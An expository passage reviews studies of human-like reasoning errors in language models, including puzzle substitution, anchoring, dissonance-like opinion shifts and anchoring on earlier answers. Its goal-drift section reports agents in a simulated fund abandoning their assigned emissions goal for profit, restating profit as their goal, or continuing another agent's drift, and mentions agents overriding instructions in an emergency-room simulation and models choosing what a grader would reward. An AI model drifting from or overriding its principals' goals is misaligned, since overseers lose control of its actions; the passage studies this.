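The boat-racing system had only a score to guide it, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents, can also be told what a score is meant to measure. Suppose a firm asks a model to choose between two projects, explaining that the goal is customer satisfaction and that its survey measures this only roughly. The model may correctly explain why the survey is unreliable and then recommend the project with the higher score, which would look like surrogation in a person.

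A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human mistakes. A student who copies a classmate's homework copies the arithmetic errors too, without doing any arithmetic. In the same way, a model might reproduce a human error without having whatever causes it in people.

Researchers can test whether a model is copying human mistakes by writing new versions of well-known psychology experiments, for which it has no human answers to copy. They can also check whether the conditions that bring on a mistake in people, such as distraction or pressure from a boss, bring it on in a model. Even a close match doesn't rule out copying, because models also train on psychology papers that describe how people behave under those conditions.

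A model's earlier words can also affect its later ones in a way that has no exact human equivalent. To produce each word, the model processes its context window, the text it can use at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and its own previous answers. An earlier answer can therefore change a later one even if the model has nothing like a wish to be consistent.

### Answering an easier question

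Some early language models were more likely than people to make the mistakes that Kahneman attributes to substitution. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 on 150 puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. They used new puzzles because the models had probably seen the famous ones in training. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

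The table compares the models with 455 people, each of whom solved a few of the puzzles.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only a short answer | 88% | 10% |

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because they seldom understood the puzzles. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". Models began making the human-like mistake as they improved, then stopped making it as they improved further.

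GPT-3 seems to have answered an easier question than the one in the puzzle. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the "more than" phrase from puzzles like the potato-and-camera one, which turned them into simple subtraction. GPT-3 then got all of them right. So it could subtract, and had been subtracting where the puzzle called for something else.

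People give the easy answer because it comes to mind with little effort and they don't check it. A language model passes the text through its network once for each word it produces, whether the question is easy or hard, so it saves no effort by answering an easier question. Hagendorff and Fabi likewise say that cognitive ease isn't a mechanism inside the model. They suggest that GPT-3 was following patterns in the wording, which would lead to the same answers people give, but for a different reason.

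Writing out the steps helped GPT-3 roughly as stopping to think helps people, though it replaced more than half of the tempting answers it avoided with other wrong answers. ChatGPT-4 solved most puzzles without written reasoning, so that can't be the main reason for its success. Hagendorff and colleagues think it had something like a well-trained intuition. They produced a similar improvement in GPT-3 by first showing it examples with solutions. On puzzles like the potato-and-camera one, 30 examples raised its score from 0% to about 78%.

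Puzzles that ChatGPT-4 had nearly mastered reveal little about the models of 2025 and 2026. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how models compare things by a numerical property, such as cities by population. A model might give correct populations for two cities when asked about each, and still pick the wrong one as larger. The comparison task is closer to surrogation than the puzzles are, because the models often had good information and failed to use it.

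The study identifies three cues that could be drawing models away from the numbers: how popular each thing is, which one the question mentions first, and how closely its name is associated with words for "large". Popularity fits substitution well, since "Which city is more famous?" is an easier question than "Which city has more people?" The order of the names doesn't fit, because it isn't a property of the cities. A model that follows both cues may just be using whatever statistical hints the text offers.

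To learn more about the cause, researchers could invent a set of cities, give a model their populations in a document, and mention some far more often than others. If the model still favored the frequently mentioned cities, it couldn't be repeating anything people had written about them, though it might still have learned from human writing that famous cities tend to be large.

### Numbers in the prompt

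Many firms now use language models to grade work such as help desk replies. If models favor numbers as people do, they might give too much weight to a response time of four minutes and too little to a description of how well the reply solved the problem.

Most research on models and numbers concerns other effects. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) studied anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Many models' answers moved toward the anchor, but by varying amounts, and the study's measure of how much the anchor contributed to an answer didn't always agree with how the answer moved. According to the study, such results don't imply that models share the mental process behind human anchoring.

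*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how language models internally represent several numerical properties at once. The models tended to exaggerate real correlations between properties, and irrelevant numbers in a prompt changed the internal representations considerably. This gives some reason to worry about graders, since an irrelevant number might affect their judgments.

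Neither study shows that a model gives a relevant attribute more weight because it is expressed as a number. To show that, an experimenter has to switch which attribute is expressed as a number while keeping the information the same, as Chang, Kirgios and colleagues did with hotels. No such test on language models appears to have been published, so there is no evidence yet on whether they show quantification fixation.

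An experimenter could easily test this by having a model choose between the same two help-desk replies thousands of times. Half of the trials would give speed as a number and quality in words, and the rest would do the reverse. If the format changed the model's choices, the experimenter could ask it to convert both attributes to numbers before choosing. People seem to give more weight to attributes expressed as numbers largely because numbers are easy to compare. If the same were true of models, the conversion should remove the effect.

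### Changing an opinion after writing an essay

Dissonance-like behavior has attracted more attention. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the induced-compliance method for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the model write 700 essays for or against Vladimir Putin, and others on a neutral topic. It then answered four questions about Putin's leadership on a seven-point scale. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge.

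In the first experiment, with 50 conversations in each group, GPT-4o rated Putin much more favorably after writing an essay in his favor than after writing a neutral one (d = 2.16), and much less favorably after writing one against him (d = 1.80). These effects are several times larger than those usually found in people.

The second experiment had 900 conversations. In half, the researchers told GPT-4o it could freely choose which essay to write, but added that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it what to write. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from that of the matching neutral group, in standard deviations.

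| Essay | Told what to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three-quarters of the change happened without any choice, but offering a choice increased it in both directions, as dissonance theory predicts for people. To test whether better essays explained the increase, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, but leave open how closely its behavior reflects what happens in people.

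Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer the simpler explanation that any text in the context window can influence what a model writes next, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first experiment in three versions and, in some conversations, put a finished essay in the user's message. The model's ratings moved toward the essay's position in all three. A model that didn't write the essay has nothing to justify, so most of the original effect probably doesn't depend on self-justification.

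However, Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, which their explanation fits least well. They argue that small changes in wording often have large and surprising effects on models, which is true but doesn't explain why this change had the effect dissonance theory predicts, in both directions. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate the criticism, and point out that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and never claimed it was sentient.

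GPT-4o showed an effect of choice, but the nearly 5,000 students tested by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues did not. The model therefore behaved like the people in decades of published papers rather than those in the largest experiment, as one would expect if it had learned the pattern from writing about psychology. The evidence is only circumstantial, since a model and a student might respond differently to an offer of choice for many reasons. For instance, GPT-4o may have begun by announcing its decision when offered a choice, which would have added another statement on that side to the conversation.

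Other models also change their stated opinions without having argued for anything. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 political questions, had them read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, and asked again. Stated positions shifted by 27.2% for Grok 4, 18.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 13.5% for GPT-5. The models' actions also shifted in tasks where each available action implied a position. GPT-5's stated positions shifted much more, by 54.7%, after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety.

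Some researchers have tried to build dissonance into language models. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people, based on language models, that follow psychological theories of attitude change. One has a component that checks for conflicts between its actions and its idea of itself. The researchers expected its attitudes to change less if it first reflected on its values, as self-affirmation is supposed to do in people. At first they changed more, apparently because thinking about ethics made the later task seem more objectionable. The researchers got the expected effect only after adding more scaffolding. Because they adjusted the simulation until it behaved like a person, it can show that the theory is workable, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models justify themselves.

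### Sticking to an earlier answer

For surrogation to happen through self-justification, a manager who has repeatedly chosen projects by their scores must become more confident that choosing this way was right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's confidence in an answer grows because it has given that answer.

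Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it change its answer, sometimes after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. In some trials the model's first answer was visible to it, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer.

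Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

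The model did more than copy what it saw. In a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the replaced answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

So far, Gemma resembles a person who has grown attached to a decision. But self-justification should also lead such a person to play down criticism, and Gemma overreacted to it. When the advice contradicted its first answer, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as it should have, given the advice's stated accuracy. Even after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the boost from seeing its answer, it overreacted by a factor of two. A manager who behaved this way would defend the survey until somebody objected and then give it up too easily.

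*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tests more directly how an earlier answer affects a later one. The study covered 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Armstrong asked each model pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong supplied the model's first answer, so that two conversations were identical except for a single "Yes" or "No", and measured how much that word changed the second answer.

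In each model, most of the influence depended on one pattern of internal activity, which was the same for topics as different as foods and social groups. When Armstrong removed the pattern, at most 17% of the effect remained, while removing a random pattern left most of it. The effect doesn't always make a model more consistent. For some pairs of questions, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely, and in one model a change to the general instructions reversed how it used the pattern.

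This is good evidence that a model's earlier answer can influence a later one without anything like discomfort. The models hadn't chosen their first answers, and nobody had asked them to be consistent. A careful reasoner should ignore a forced answer because it is no evidence about chess, though some of the influence might be reasonable inference, since something that counts as a sport is more likely to be physically demanding.

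*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models remembered their chosen options too favorably and distorted neutral features to suit them. This is closer to what the help-desk technician does in deciding that a high ticket count really is good service. But none of these experiments shows pressure to raise a measure followed by greater trust in it.

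Bentley's chess experiment could be adapted to test whether acting on a measure makes a language model trust it more. A model would recommend projects to a boss who sees only the projects' survey scores, then continue without the boss and estimate how accurate the survey is. A second copy of the model would read the same recommendations, labeled as somebody else's, and make the same estimate. If both copies came to trust the survey equally, the text of the recommendations would be responsible, and it would not matter whether the model had made them itself.

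### Keeping a temporary goal

Agents based on language models can work on a task long enough to drift from its original purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment fund. An agent traded stocks over many quarters, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

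In the part of the study closest to surrogation, the agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make money to do that. Once the fund was large enough, the agent was supposed to sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones. Arike and colleagues use "intrinsification" for the danger that an AI system adopts a means as a permanent goal. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each agent with one that had pursued the real goal from the start. For example, if the comparison agent put 80% of its budget into clean stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift was 0.2.

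Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always returned to the real goal, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. When the researchers combined the switch with emails and news articles that favored profit, and then asked the agents their goal, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

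GPT-4o mini therefore acted on the temporary goal and stated it as its own, which looks a lot like a person who has forgotten what a measure was for. But its original instructions remained in the context window throughout. Arike and colleagues tested whether the model drifted because those instructions were so far back. They replaced the profit-making period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word). With one exception, drift fell sharply, so distance alone explains little of it.

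The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random sentences. Drift rose as these replies accumulated, especially in the models that had drifted most before. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history. The researchers consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, the agents were more like the manager who keeps multiplying costs by 1.5 after the accounting method has changed than one who never learned what the figure was for.

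Newer models drift less from their goals, but some still continue an earlier model's drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same simulated fund. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters when they were under pressure to abandon their goal but had no temporary goal to give up. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the study's settings.

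Many of the models that drifted could still state the goal. After taking over from an agent that had stayed with its temporary goal for too long, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. In at least one case, ambiguous instructions were partly responsible. GPT-5-mini had trouble until the instructions specified that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held, and then it followed the goal perfectly. An agent that can state its purpose and acts on part of it hasn't lost that purpose, so these results show a similar outcome with a different cause.

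Drift can also reflect a model's other training. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues instructed agents in an emergency room to put insured patients first, but pressed them to treat the sickest first. An agent that gives in may be following values it learned earlier, and many people would prefer that it did. The effect of an inherited history also varied a lot between the two simulations, so results from the investment fund may not apply to other kinds of work.

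An agent could lose its purpose more literally if software cuts or summarizes its earlier context to make room. A summary might keep "raise the survey score above 8.5" but leave out which customers the survey misses. The agent would then be like a manager who inherits a target from someone who has left the firm. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the full history, another a summary with only the target, and a third a summary with both the target and its purpose. If only the agent without the purpose trusted the survey too much, the cause would be lost information, as in a firm with high staff turnover.

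### A test of surrogation itself

No published experiment appears to have tested surrogation itself in a language model. The essays about Putin involved no measure. In the simulated fund, profit was a separate goal that the agent had to pursue for a while, not an estimate of emissions.

The experiment could use the same basic design as for managers. A model would estimate the true gain from a project that raises a survey score by 10 points, when the survey is either accurate or poor, and then choose between that project and another. Current models would probably get the estimate right if the instructions stated the correct weight, so the experimenter should have them infer it from ordinary documents, such as past scores and later interview results.

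Estimates near 10 for both surveys would mean the model gave the score too much weight. If its estimates were right but it still chose the project with the higher score, it might have taken the score as a hint about what the user wanted, or expected a grader to reward that choice. Telling the model that a coin toss had decided which measure it would see should weaken the hint.

Even a clear positive result would not show whether the model had copied the mistake from people. Researchers could investigate this by training two small models on the same text, but removing passages in which people treat a score as the goal from one model's training data. If only the model trained on those passages made the mistake, it would have learned it from human writing. If both did, researchers would have to look for a cause in how the models process a measure.
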